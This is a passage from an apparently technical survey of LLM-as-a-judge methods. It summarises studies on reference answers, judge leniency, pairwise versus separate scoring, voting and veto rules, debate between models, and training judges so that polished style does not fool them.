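| Written by a human | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by humans | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference is much worse than none, because the judge rejects right answers that contradict it. An irrelevant reference does no harm. GPT-4o references that people had checked did nearly as well as human-written ones, with a difference within the margin of error, so people can check a model's answers instead of spending an hour writing each one.

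Incomplete references are a more common problem on factual questions, where several answers or spellings may be acceptable. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) graded 624 answers against references. The judge wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references didn't include everything acceptable. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is a reason to check the answer again.

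Summaries are an extreme case, since one article can have thousands of good summaries. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave judges a correct reference summary and asked them to find errors in another summary of the same news article. The judges did no better with the reference than without it (balanced accuracy of 55% against 57%). Giving them the article improved their precision, but adding the reference to the article removed 82% of that gain. Perhaps the judges treated true statements as errors because the reference summary didn't contain them.

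### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference can help only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges by replacing true references with false ones. For each question from four factual datasets, they prepared one sentence giving the true answer and another giving a substitute. The judge graded both sentences twice, first against the true reference and then against the substitute. It had to decide whether each sentence agreed with the reference provided, even if that reference was false.

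Some substitutes were random answers of the same type, such as the name of an unrelated person for a question about a goalkeeper. Others were plausible wrong answers from GPT-5, such as another goalkeeper. The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | True reference → random substitute | True reference → plausible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
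| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every sentence would score 50%, and GPT-4o probably got its 49.8% mostly this way. The researchers found that judges lost the most accuracy by rejecting sentences that matched the substitute. Llama's score is too low for this to be the only cause, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the sentences that gave the true answer, although these contradicted the reference in its prompt.

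The judges departed from the reference more when the substitute was a famous person, and less on facts that change quickly, where a model's own knowledge is probably weaker. Changing the prompt helped only partly. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss with random substitutes on SciQ from 49 points to 34, while worked examples left it at 49. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased that loss to 66 points, though it slightly reduced the loss with plausible substitutes. Reasoning seems to make it easier for the model to justify its own answer, yet models trained to reason did much better, and GPT-5 was almost unaffected.

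Ignoring an absurd reference isn't always a fault. Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges correctly overrule a wrong reference, as a developer with a faulty answer key would want. It would be more worrying if judges ignored a true reference because their own answer was wrong. One of Lee and colleagues' tests covers this case, using questions on which the judge's answer differed from the true reference. Accuracy was nearly the same whether the judge was given the true reference or its own answer in place of it. The researchers conclude that judges follow references that match their beliefs, but the result also means that the judges followed true references about as well, even though these contradicted their own answers.

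That agrees with the large gains judges made when given human references on questions they had failed. The remaining risk is that a judge strongly favors an answer that is wrong for the task, for example because a long-stable fact has recently changed or a company defines a common term in its own way. A developer can test for this by including a few such cases among the test items with known answers.

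### What judges do without a reference

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human graders on the subset that people checked. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing verdicts with and without references on a sample before relying on a judge that has none. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar leniency in scores. Ratings given without a reference cluster near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to pick the best of several answers.

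A stronger judge may err in the other direction. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, asked 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain type of cell. They computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Judges graded the answers with the computed answer, with the material the system had retrieved, or with neither.

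| Judge | What it received | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 |

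Without a reference, Claude rejected nearly a third of the right answers, while Qwen was lenient and close to useless. Qwen gave first place to the system that retrieved nothing, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were right. With the retrieved material, Claude passed 20.8% of the answers, almost exactly the true share, but only because the wrong answers it passed offset the right ones it rejected.

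### Showing the judge a source

Retrieved material hardly helped Claude on the solar cell questions, but showing the judge a source has made a large difference in other tests. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims to check against documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was 57 to 59% without the document and 78 to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it was less accurate without the document than the cheapest was with it.

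In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues' judges had to decide whether an answer agreed with a particular text, which contained what they needed. Han and colleagues' judges had to decide whether a statistic was true of the whole literature, and eight passages can't confirm a median over hundreds of papers. Even for questions about a single paper, Claude accepted 30% of wrong answers with the passages and 35% without. A paper often reports several devices, and a passage may not make clear which one the question is about. An answer that agrees with a source can also be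 false if the source is wrong or out of date.

Extra reference text can be unnecessary or harmful. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still caught 98% of the errors it found with the full source, which reduces the computation needed for the check. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. A plausible but wrong document did more damage, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

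### Checking claims one by one

A developer can also split an answer into claims and compare each with the relevant part of the source. A small entailment model, which only decides whether one statement follows from another, can do the comparison. In Kumar and colleagues' test on answers based on a source, this method found 92.7% of the errors, while an LLM judge given the same source found 91.5%. The small model also raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which reword the source heavily, the small model's balanced accuracy was 52%, barely above chance.

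An LLM judge can use part of the method. When the researchers numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Checking claims separately can still miss something the answer leaves out.

### Running code

Execution logs give the judge evidence that it can't get from the answer alone. One of Han and colleagues' six systems answered by writing database queries, and its wrong answers were unusually convincing. Claude accepted 46.6% of them when it saw only the question and answer, but 26.0% when it also saw the queries and their results. For example, it noticed that a query had computed a mean instead of a median. The share of right answers it accepted also fell, from about 84% to 76%, but its balanced accuracy rose from about 69% to 75%.

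When Claude had the computed answer, it accepted only 0.8% of the wrong answers. The computed answer also came from a query, but one the researchers wrote independently of the system under test. An independent calculation or a good set of tests can expose a misread question, but running the generator's own code can't.

### Choosing among them

The following options run roughly from the most to the least reliable, so a developer can use the first one that fits:

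1. If an independent program can compute the answer or test it, use the program's result. A judge is needed only to match free text against that result.
2. If the question has one right answer and people have checked a reference, give the judge the reference and ask only whether the candidate agrees with it. Review a sample of the rejections, because the reference may be incomplete.
3. If the answer has to agree with a known text, show the judge the relevant passages and have it check each claim. Leave out reference summaries.
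4. If there is neither a reference nor a source, have a strong model solve the question without seeing the candidates. Do this only if tests on labelled questions of the same kind show that it improves the verdicts, and preferably use a model from a different family than the generator.
5. If no available model can solve most of the questions, or if many different answers would be acceptable, don't use a model's answer as a reference. On questions with a right answer, a person who can work it out has to check the verdicts that matter.

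## Changing the instructions, the comparison format or the number of judges

Besides supplying an answer to compare against, a developer can reword the instructions, show the judge the answers one at a time instead of side by side, or add judges. Rewording the instructions well and showing answers separately mostly help weaker judges. Adding judges helps only with a suitable voting rule, because a majority vote among lenient judges can accept more wrong answers than a single one of them would.

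### Rules, rubrics and wording

Most of LLMBar's misleading pairs contain a plain correct answer and a more polished but inferior one. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues tested several prompts on these pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge. The first column of results averages four groups of pairs, and the other two show the groups where the choice of prompt made the most and least difference.

| Prompt | All misleading pairs | Rival answers a neighboring question (134 pairs) | GPT-4 wrote the rival to be unhelpful or wrong (47 pairs) |
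|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% | 64.2% | 76.6% |
| Explicit rules | 80.8% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Rules and brief reasoning | 76.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Rules and self-written criteria | 82.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| Rules and a self-written answer | 82.6% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Rules, criteria and answer | 82.8% | 85.4% | 72.3% |

The rules were general. One was to check first whether an answer "honestly executes the instruction". The rules added 14.5 points where the rival answered a different question, which is the fault this one describes, but only 1 point where the rival was wrong or unhelpful in some other way, so telling a judge what matters did little to help it notice other errors. The self-written criteria and answer together added another 2 points overall, which is within the margin of error for 319 pairs.

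Asking for brief reasoning before the verdict lowered performance by 4 points. Zeng and colleagues observed that judges often favored the answer with better surface quality even more strongly when they reasoned first. Models trained to reason may not show this drop, since GPT-5.6 did slightly better on LLMBar with reasoning than without.

Newer models also need less help from the prompt. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report that GLM-5.1 got 90% of all 419 LLMBar pairs right with one fixed prompt. On the same pairs, GPT-4 got about 76% right with its plain prompt and 87% with its best one.

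A judge may also apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question, rewarding detail in one pair and brevity in the next. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* calls this "situational preference". Its remedy is to have the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. On sets of six similar answers, judges then contradicted themselves 16.1% less often when the order of the two answers was swapped, so a judge that had done so on 40% of pairs would now do so on about 34%. The number of verdicts that would have to change to fit a single ranking also fell by 11.0%. Both figures measure consistency rather than accuracy. A rubric that rewarded length would also make a judge consistent, so somebody should read a few rubrics before relying on them.

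Asking a judge to be strict or lenient is riskier. Laddha and colleagues tried both on small judges that had the reference answer. When the judges were told to give partial credit and forgive errors, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while Qwen3-14B's fell by only 0.1 points. When told to be strict, Phi-4-mini dropped from 87.6% to 75.7% if it reasoned first, but only from 88.2% to 86.9% if it answered immediately. Perhaps reasoning gave it more chances to find fault with right answers. Wording may matter even more without a reference. On the image questions discussed earlier, an instruction to be conservative changed one judge's verdicts a great deal and another's hardly at all.

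Among stronger judges, the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models check 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answer supplied. They varied the prompt length and the amount of reasoning, making 60 combinations. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but this overstates how well the judges did, because for 553 of the answers the label was the verdict that at least 90% of the combinations agreed on. Neither longer prompts nor more reasoning changed accuracy much.

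Longer prompts lowered "leniency" by 28.9 points, where leniency means the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. This affects few verdicts. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so the drop amounts to about six errors. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points.

### Why comparing answers can magnify their style

In pairwise judging, the judge has to find some difference between two answers. If they seem equally correct, it may decide by tone. A judge that scores each answer alone on a scale from 1 to 7 may detect the tone of each and still give both a 6.

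Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. In the first test, both answers in each pair followed every formatting instruction, but a model had rewritten one of them to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. The judges were told to consider only the formatting instructions. They gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% when comparing them directly.

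The next test used ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench. After recording which of two answers a judge preferred, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts. The rewrite then won about 35% of the time in direct comparisons and 9% of the time when the judge scored the answers separately. The test had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some of these reversals may have come from o3-mini's better prose or from chance. But both formats used the same rewrites, so better prose and chance don't explain why direct comparisons were much less stable.

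Unlike these reversals, another test made clear which answer was better. The researchers made answers break one, two or all three of the formatting instructions, then made them more assertive. The added assertiveness made judges much less accurate when they compared these answers with fully compliant ones, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions. It hardly affected judges that scored the answers separately.

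### Assessing each answer before comparing

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found that a judge can notice a flaw and still pick the flawed answer. They read 100 explanations for wrong pairwise verdicts on LLMBar, and 64 correctly described what was wrong with the rival answer.

Their method, PRePair, is designed to make the judge's choice reflect what it finds in each answer. The judge first writes a short assessment of each answer in a separate call, seeing only the question and that answer. In a third call, it sees both answers and both assessments and picks a winner. One LLMBar instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, while the rival lists several examples, including self-driving cars, voice assistants and medical diagnosis. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two directly,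 it praised the list for its breadth. When it assessed the list alone, it pointed out that the instruction asked for a single example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

The table compares three methods on LLMBar's misleading pairs and on MT-Bench, where the standard is a human vote.

| Judge | LLMBar: scored separately | LLMBar: compared | LLMBar: PRePair | MT-Bench: scored separately | MT-Bench: compared | MT-Bench: PRePair |
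|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Judges were more accurate on LLMBar when they scored each answer separately than when they compared answers side by side, but the test set exaggerates the difference. ChatGPT judges had filtered the pairs using side-by-side comparison. Those judges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that model's low score in the side-by-side format is partly a result of the selection. Compared with that format, GPT-4o gained only about six correct pairs out of 319 from separate scoring, and one from PRePair.

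PRePair helps weaker judges more, and the benefit seems to come from assessing each answer separately. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the same two assessments with both answers in view, its accuracy was 37.6%, close to its accuracy in an ordinary comparison. PRePair needs two extra calls for a single pair, but a developer who ranks many answers to one question can reuse each answer's assessment in every comparison.

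### When pairwise judging is still the better choice

On MT-Bench, all four judges in the table agreed with people more often when they compared answers directly than when they scored each one separately. Part of this gap also arose because the separate scores were whole numbers, so two answers often tied when people had preferred one. Jeong and colleagues therefore used finer scores on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, which has no ties. Direct comparison still did better, with 93.9% against 90.2% for GPT-4o and 95.8% against 88.6% for GPT-4.

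Comparison therefore suits answers that are all acceptable but differ in quality, such as two sound essays. It also works better for some rankings of models, such as the ranking on obscure factual questions described earlier. A judge's leniency doesn't affect comparison.

Even recent judges can change many of their verdicts when they score answers separately instead of comparing them directly. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate scores agreed with its direct comparisons on 69% of pairs when the answers came from six different models, but on only 33% when all the answers came from one model. Some of the mismatches are probably due to tied scores.

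A developer can use both formats by first checking each answer alone for correctness, then comparing only the ones that pass. This follows the order Tan and colleagues proposed for JudgeBench, where style counts only between equally correct answers. It will work only if the first check rejects enough wrong answers, which a single lenient judge may not do.

### Majority votes and vetoes

A panel of judges might seem to solve this problem, but the usual voting rule can make it worse. Take five judges that each accept 96% of right answers (TPR) and reject 25% of wrong ones (TNR), and suppose that their errors are independent. If $r$ is the probability that one judge rejects an answer, the probability that at least $k$ of the five do is

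$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ rejections}) = \sum_{j=k}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, r^j (1-r)^{5-j}$$

with $r = 0.25$ for a wrong answer and $r = 0.04$ for a right one. A majority vote rejects an answer at three votes. A minority veto rejects it at fewer.

| Rule | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25% | 96% |
| Majority (three rejections needed) | 10% | 99.9% |
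| Two-vote veto | 37% | 98.5% |
| One-vote veto | 76% | 82% |

Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency most judges share. Each of these judges accepts a wrong answer three times out of four, so a majority accepts it nine times out of ten. The one-vote veto rejects most wrong answers but also nearly a fifth of the right ones.

Whether the one-vote veto is better than a majority vote depends on how many of the answers are right. If 500 out of 1,000 are right, the veto rejects about 330 more wrong answers than the majority does, but also 92 more right ones. If 925 are right, it rejects only 49 more wrong answers and 170 more right ones.

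The rates in this example come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The study had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and people labelled the feedback from six of those language models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Majority voting among the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges rejected it caught 30.9% of invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones.

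The veto was also less affected by missing or unreadable verdicts, which made up almost 10% of the total. The majority rule needs eight votes in favor, so each of these verdicts counts against the comment. Its estimate of a generator's pass rate was off by up to 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 after the researchers repaired the data. The veto counts only explicit rejections, and its largest error was 2.8 points. But Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four votes because it worked best on the labelled feedback, so a developer would need labelled answers to set it. Even with this threshold, the veto let 69% of invalid comments through.

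### How shared errors weaken a panel

The calculation for five judges assumed independent errors. If 14 judges with the same error rates erred independently, a majority vote would reject about 4% of invalid comments and a four-vote veto about 48%. Jain and colleagues measured 19% and 31%. The difference arises partly because their judges' error rates varied, but shared errors would have the same effect, since judges that err together behave more like a single judge. A majority vote is therefore less harmful than the calculation suggests, and a veto is less useful.

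*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) cites an estimate by Kohli that nine leading judges from seven model families provide about as much information as two independent ones. If the five judges in the example were equivalent to only two independent judges, a one-vote veto would reject about 44% of wrong answers instead of 76%, and accept 92% of right ones.

Shared errors also explain why panels add little accuracy in practice. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten three-judge panels from their five best small judges, and the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. Asking one model several times also helps little. When Yang and colleagues took a majority of five verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the verdicts' errors had a correlation of at least 0.94.

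A majority vote is more useful when judges differ mainly in strictness. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of the items it checked, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%. A majority vote evens out these differences. If any single judge could reject an item, at most 41.7% would pass, even if more were right.

Evidence from outside the panel helps more than adding another judge. In Shu's main experiment, seven judges voted on 3,241 programs and got 569 wrong. In 370 of those cases, at least five judges voted for the wrong verdict, so changing one vote could not have corrected it. One vote can change the verdict only when the panel splits 4 to 3, which happened for 16% of the programs.

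In those close cases, Shu replaced one vote on the winning side with the result of running about a fifth of the available tests. This raised the panel's overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, but using the test result alone gave 87.6%. Shu's tests came from the same suite that defined correctness, so they could never reject a correct program. A developer's own tests may do worse, but a panel is still a poor substitute for tests where they exist.

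### Debate between judges

In one kind of debate between models, several judges discuss an answer and then vote. The results have mostly been disappointing. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, GPT-4 scored 78.9% with a discussion method called ChatEval and 80.8% with the same rules but no discussion. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that ChatEval raised Qwen3-4B's rate of contradictory verdicts from 13% to 33% on the easier answer sets. With a larger Qwen model, ChatEval also raised the rate on the easier sets but lowered it on the harder ones.

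Laddha and colleagues found that none of their debates between judges beat the strongest participant judging alone. They suggest that a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread to a judge that had been right.

Yang and colleagues seem to report the opposite. When they paired weak judges with strong ones, accuracy after the debate was up to 32 points higher than in the first round. But their program counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened, so part of the gain may be an artifact. The debates may also have been no better than using the strong judge alone, since Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% and GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% without a partner.

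### Debate before a weaker judge

Another kind of debate is meant to let a judge supervise models that are better at the task than it is. The models argue and the judge decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, call the earlier evidence mixed. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. The benefit shrinks when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that the debaters had mainly been passing on evidence. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, found weak or no gains on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

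Elasky and colleagues used tasks of this last type: 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, answers the problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the answer and may agree or disagree. Both then write two rounds of arguments, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the main baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. Earlier experiments often made a model defend an answer it thought wrong, which can make the baseline artificially weak, but this study did not.

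The score is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Stronger model → judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking: without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
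| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is better than what most of the strict instructions and vetoes described above achieved, since those catch more wrong answers partly by rejecting more answers of every kind. But the size of the gain depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

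According to Elasky and colleagues, success requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition was met in the two pairings that didn't improve. The critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to read. With only five pairings, this explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, and the effects of the two conditions can't be separated from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability.

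In 94 to 99% of cases, judges that saw only the answer and the critic's first response reached the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate. The later arguments added nothing measurable. One independent critique is therefore enough for a single verdict, and it costs less than a full debate.

In the successful pairings, the judge with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts. A developer who trusts the critic, which is the stronger model, could therefore ask it directly and skip the weaker judge. The critique is useful when the developer doesn't trust the critic, because it gives the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails. Before relying on the critique, the developer should compare the critic's and the judge's accuracy on labelled answers and read some transcripts to see whether the judge runs the test.

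## Training judges to withstand convincing wrong answers

Prompts, panels and debates don't change the judge model. Training does, and it can make the judge better at finding errors. But a judge learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training pairs, which may be a difference in style.

### How easy pairs teach style

The usual preference loss for one pair, introduced earlier for reward models, is

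$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. Each training step pushes the lead up with a force of $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and only about 0.05 when the lead is 3. Suppose that a strong model wrote every right answer and a weak model every wrong one. Neat formatting is easier to detect than a mistake in algebra, so the judge learns formatting first. The lead grows, the push fades, and the judge has little reason left to learn algebra.

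The loss also stays the same if both scores rise by the same amount. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that such scores can be compared only among answers to the same question, so a single pass mark for all questions has no basis.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a feature such as bold type gives away. If it appears in a share $p_c$ of one model's answers and $p_r$ of the other's, a guess based on that feature alone picks the chosen answer with accuracy

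$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If a formatting feature appears in 90% of one model's answers and 30% of another's, a judge can use that feature alone to tell their answers apart with 80% accuracy. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because they would still format their answers differently. A simple classifier that saw only formatting separated the answers of one pair of models with an AUROC of 0.83 and those of another pair perfectly.

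The researchers trained chatbots, not judges, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies a loss of the same form to the model's own probabilities. A small OLMo model's average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.1 points when the answers came from a fixed pair of models, but rose by 4.8 points when they came from many models and an LLM judge ranked them. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge helped three of the four models tested, but less than adding the judge did.

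### Taking both answers from one generator

If one model writes both answers, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal unless its style changes when it is wrong. Singh, Xu and colleagues built their training pairs this way in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025). The strict score of their largest judge, Mistral-24B, rose from 38.0% to 71.1% on mathematics answers from strong generators. They didn't train a second judge on pairs written by two different models, so the gain from using one generator is unknown. They also didn't test ordinary chat.

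Very weak and very strong generators tend to yield fewer pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, because they get many questions wrong every time or right every time. In the study's ICLR 2026 version, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, the weakest generator gave both right and wrong answers in 20 attempts on 36% of the mathematics problems, a mid-strength one on 65%, and the strongest, Llama 3.3 70B, on 47%. Llama did so on only 34% of the exam questions, which were easier. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), if the model keeps answering an easy problem correctly, a program introduces an error by swapping an operator or flipping a sign.

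### Inserting a single error

A changed sign may leave an answer that contradicts itself, which strong models' mistakes rarely do. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this by carrying the error forward:

1. A program builds a chain of logical steps and checks each one with a symbolic prover.
2. It corrupts one step and recomputes every later step as if the corrupted one were true.
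3. For most error types, the prover confirms that the corrupted step doesn't follow from the steps before it.
4. A model puts both chains into words, using the same names and background.

The judge learns to find the first bad step. When judges chose among eight solutions to logic problems, this training raised the average score from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither judge's score fell on any of the seven logic tests. But the best judges trained on other step-by-step data scored 0.575 and 0.610, so the inserted errors added little beyond what that data provides. Chi and Wang didn't measure whether the training worsened performance on ordinary chat.

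### Making style useless as a clue

A developer could write every right and wrong answer in several styles and train on all the combinations, as RM-Bench does for testing. The difficulty is that a rewrite may change the content. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use ties instead. Their method, Crome, first has a model make an answer better or worse on one quality, such as factuality. It then shows pairs of answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the judge should score them equally, whatever their style. The loss has a term for each kind of pair:

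$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The second term is smallest when $\Delta = 0$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. These are RewardBench results for pairwise judges built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM, an earlier method, also adds comparisons meant to break the link with style.

| Training | Hard chat | Ordinary chat | Safety | Reasoning |
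|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 63.6% | 97.9% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 71.1% | 97.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 72.3% | 97.5% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome gained 8.7 points on hard chat and lost 0.4 on ordinary chat, though that loss could be chance. A version that scores each answer separately gained 7.0 points on hard chat and lost 1.0 on ordinary chat, but RRM did better than this version on hard chat (69.2% against 65.8%). Crome's advantage over RRM is therefore clearer on safety and reasoning. The ties also matter, since every version trained with them was more robust than one trained on the altered answers alone.

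### Rewarding a correct verdict

Reinforcement learning can train the judge's reasoning without anyone writing example explanations. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a judge reason about each pair of answers several times and rewarded the attempts that reached the right verdict. They gave an additional reward when the verdict was right in both answer orders. In 5,000 of the 22,000 training pairs, the rival was a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. In the rest, it answered an altered version of the user's request.

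An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, trained on the same data with DPO, which makes it a useful control. JudgeBench scores are strict.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 32.3% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 30.2% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 73.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 48.6% | 69.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 70B, DPO | 56.6% | 82.1% | 93.8% |
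| Llama 70B, reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 82.7% | 93.3% |

At 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning beat DPO by 11.8 points on JudgeBench and also did better on RewardBench, whose pairs are mostly easier. At 70 billion, it scored 3.4 points higher on JudgeBench and 0.5 points lower on RewardBench, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers chose which version of each model to keep by its RewardBench score, so the table may slightly understate any loss on that benchmark. The larger drawback is the computation the judge needs to write out its reasoning for every verdict.

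The reward requires reliable labels, which *JURIST* (2026) gets for its small code judges by running the candidate programs against tests. Training can also target the most serious errors. *OSReward* trained a 9-billion-parameter judge of computer-using agents, first using labelled examples to correct the base model's extreme leniency, then applying reinforcement learning to failed runs that the judge still passed.

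### How long a trained judge stays useful

The pairs in a training set come from the models available when it was built. To find out what happens when those models change, Singh and colleagues had nine models answer olympiad-style mathematics problems. A weaker, mostly older group got 17 to 26% right, and a stronger, mostly newer group got 42 to 50%. The researchers built separate training sets from the two groups' answers, using the same questions.

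GPT-4o wrote sample judgments for each pair. One training method had the judge imitate the judgments with the right verdict (supervised fine-tuning), another used DPO to favor right judgments over wrong ones, and a third combined the two. No judge trained on answers from its own base model. These are strict scores on new questions for the combined method, with accuracy on the weaker generators' answers first and on the stronger generators' answers second:

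| Judge | Untrained | Trained on weaker generators | Trained on stronger generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% / 27.8% | 58.5% / 55.3% | 57.6% / 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8% / 29.1% | 56.7% / 53.3% | 58.8% / 60.9% |
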